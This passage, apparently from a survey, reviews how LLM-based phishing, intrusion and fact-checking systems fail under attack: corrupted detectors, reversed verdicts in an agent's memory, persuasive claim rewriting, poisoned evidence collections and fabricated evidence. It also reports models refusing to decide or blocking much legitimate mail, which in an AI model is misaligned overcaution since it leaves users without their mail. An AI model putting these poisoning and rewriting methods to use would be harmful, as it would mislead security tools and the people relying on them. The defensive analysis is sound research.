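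Zhang's remedy is an independent check that compares the raw traffic with known examples of each kind of attack. A corrupted detector can't affect this comparison. If the check disagrees with the detectors, or the detectors disagree enough among themselves, either a language model or a fixed rule uses the check's result to make the decision.

| Corrupted detectors | Qwen, no check | Llama, no check | Qwen with check | Llama with check | Fixed rule with check |
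|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of four | 64–72% | 50–54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two of four | 29–34% | 16–21% | 91–92% | 89–90% | 100% |
| Three of four | 7–8% | 0% | 87–88% | 84% | 80–83% |

(The ranges cover two ways of choosing which detectors to corrupt.)

With one corrupted detector, the models rarely accepted the wrong answer. They usually declined to decide, even when the other three detectors agreed. Llama also declined on 63% of cases where the detectors disagreed but none was corrupted. In a company, a bad detector would therefore leave analysts with many undecided cases well before it led the model to accept wrong answers. A vote weighted by the detectors' stated confidence was 99% accurate with one corrupted detector, so the models introduced a problem that this simpler method avoids.

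These results make the independent check look better than it would be in practice. The check by itself was right in every condition, so an operator could have ignored all four detectors. When Zhang made it less reliable, the system repeated its mistakes and sometimes overruled four correct detectors. Counting the check as a fifth vote worked better with at most one corrupted detector, while using it to test the detectors' answers worked better with two or more. An operator would have to know how many detectors were corrupted to choose between the two methods.

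The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle conflicts better. The traffic came from a 2017 laboratory dataset. The corruption also didn't adapt to the defence, and an attacker who changed the traffic itself could mislead both the detectors and the check. In email, the equivalent is an attacker who controls both the message and the page it links to.

Memory can also act as a faulty tool. Chen and colleagues reversed some of the verdicts in MemoPhishAgent's memory. Recall fell from 91.4% to 84.3% with a quarter reversed, and to 74.9% with half reversed. The decline is gradual, but the agent stores its own verdicts, so one early mistake about a campaign could make it more likely to clear similar pages later.

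### Correct evidence can raise false alarms

Fact-checking offers a cleaner test of outside evidence, because researchers can give a model the right evidence and measure what changes. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that saw only a claim with classifiers that also saw correct evidence from Wikipedia, using two collections of claims, FEVER and FEVEROUS. Before any attack, evidence raised the main classifier's accuracy from 81% to 94% on FEVER and from 64% to 89% on FEVEROUS.

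They then had a language model rewrite the claims in persuasive language while trying not to change whether each claim was true. The table includes only claims the classifier judged correctly before the rewriting. In the last two rows, false claims count as the harmful items.

| After rewriting | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
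| False claims accepted | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| True claims rejected | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| Recall minus FPR | 48 points | 54 points | 38 points | 51 points |
| Safetility, tau = 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

Evidence made it much harder to pass off a false claim as true, but it also caused the classifier to reject many more true claims. Leite and colleagues think the rewriting makes a claim match its evidence less closely, so the classifier is more likely to label it false. Whether evidence helped therefore depends on the score. Recall minus FPR improved on both collections, but Safetility, already very poor, got worse.

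The second row is realistic even though an attacker has little reason to rewrite true claims, because ordinary people also write true things in persuasive language. If the classifier rejects true claims because of their style, an honest campaigner or salesperson would trigger false alarms even with no attacker involved.

These tests also skipped the step of finding the evidence. In separate tests, rewriting reduced the share of correct Wikipedia pages that appeared in the top five search results by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the search method and collection. An email agent that builds its search from the text of an email has the same weakness, because the attacker writes that text.

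The classifier did far worse against an attacker who could query it repeatedly, trying every rewriting and keeping the most damaging one. Even with correct evidence, it accepted 75.9% of false claims on FEVER and 43.4% on FEVEROUS. Without evidence, it accepted nearly all of them.

### Contaminated and deceptive evidence

Leite and colleagues used only correct evidence in their tests. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated the evidence collections used to train a fact-checker. False sentences made up 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, LIAR-RAW. They filled up to 35.2% of the evidence slots in LIAR-RAW because they were about the claims the fact-checker was learning from.

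The damage depended heavily on the task. On LIAR-RAW, which has six grades of truth, F1 fell by about half, from 0.27 to 0.14. On RAWFC, which has three, it fell by about 7%. The fact-checker did poorly on LIAR-RAW even with clean evidence, so the larger drop may not predict what would happen to a good fact-checker. Qazi and colleagues trained the model on bad evidence but tested it on clean evidence. Reading a false search result while checking a claim might reduce an agent's accuracy by more or less than this.

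They also built a filter that removes sentences unlike the rest of the retrieved evidence. It caught 70% to 86% of the planted sentences and recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW, with almost no loss on clean evidence. An existing filter, whose developers had reported 94% detection, caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences. That filter was good at spotting the garbled text that earlier attacks produced, but the planted sentences were fluent. The new filter may likewise miss the next kind of attack, since nobody has yet tried to evade it.

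Models are also easily misled when all the available evidence is false. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models rate false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without fabricated evidence. The fabricated evidence raised the average rating by 93%. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

Part of this behaviour is reasonable: domain experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so people might have changed their minds too. But the experiment undermines the idea that an agent can make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it, because several fake reports that support each other add nothing if one attacker wrote them all.

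Wan and colleagues propose having a second model look for signs of deceptive intent and warn the first. They report that the warning consistently reduced the effect of the false evidence. An operator would want to know how often the warning makes the model doubt genuine evidence, since a warning that appears on everything would only make the model block more.

### Latency, cost and new false alarms

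PhishLumos takes about a minute and costs about 25 cents per link, while MemoPhishAgent takes about 4.5 seconds. Either delay is acceptable for most email, but a chatbot user would notice a 4.5-second wait and probably give up before a minute had passed.

Money is a bigger constraint. In the earlier example of an office that receives 10,000 emails, 1% of them phishing, Grok 4.1 Fast approves about 9,400, including about three phishing emails. If each contained one link, checking them all with PhishLumos would cost about $2,350. Even if PhishLumos caught every remaining phishing email, each catch would cost about $700. If attackers switched entirely to domain-matched phishing, Grok would miss about 33 phishing emails, and each catch would cost about $70. The lookups are better value for an office that sophisticated attackers already target.

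The office could save most of the money by checking only links from unfamiliar senders. If nine in ten approved emails came from known senders, the bill would fall to about $235. But the office would then miss attacks from hacked accounts, which a list of known senders can't detect either.

The effect on false alarms depends on what the tool is allowed to change. If it can only block emails Grok approved, recall can't fall but the FPR can rise. With PhishLumos's FPR of 0.1%, the office would lose about 9 legitimate emails on top of the 495 Grok already blocks. With MemoPhishAgent's 12.5% on TR-OP, it would lose about 1,200 more. If the tool can only release emails Grok blocked, the FPR can't rise, but an attacker who fools the tool gets through. Litvak also worries about how to present tool results to models that overreact to warnings. A model that blocks two-thirds of legitimate mail after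 a mild hint about matching domains might react just as badly to a tool result like "registered 40 days ago".

Loading a page can also have side effects. Some links confirm a subscription and others work only once, so an agent that opens them can sign the recipient up for something or lock them out. Lookups that only read existing records avoid this.

### Evidence that attackers can't easily control

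Evidence is most useful when the attacker can't control it. In a phishing email, the text, the link and the linked page all come from the attacker, so agreement among them is weak evidence of safety. The company's record of past correspondence is much better, because a stranger can't add years of messages to it. Search results fall in between, since attackers can publish pages but can't easily change the information about a brand on established sites.

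The value of outside evidence also depends on how much it costs to fake, compared with what the attack could earn. Making two domains match costs about ten dollars. Waiting for a domain to age costs a little more and takes planning. Running hundreds of phishing sites without reusing a server or certificate costs far more, which is probably why hosting records work well against large campaigns. They offer much less protection against a criminal who can buy a new server to send one fake invoice and expects it to bring in $100,000.

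Finally, the evidence has to arrive before the agent acts. Of the 77,391 additional links that PhishLumos found, about a fifth had no reports from any of the roughly 90 security engines that Chiba and colleagues consulted. Some of those links may have been harmless, but a threat list can't protect an agent that opens a malicious page before it is listed. The agent can hold the email until the result comes back, but if it holds too much legitimate mail, the delays become false alarms too.
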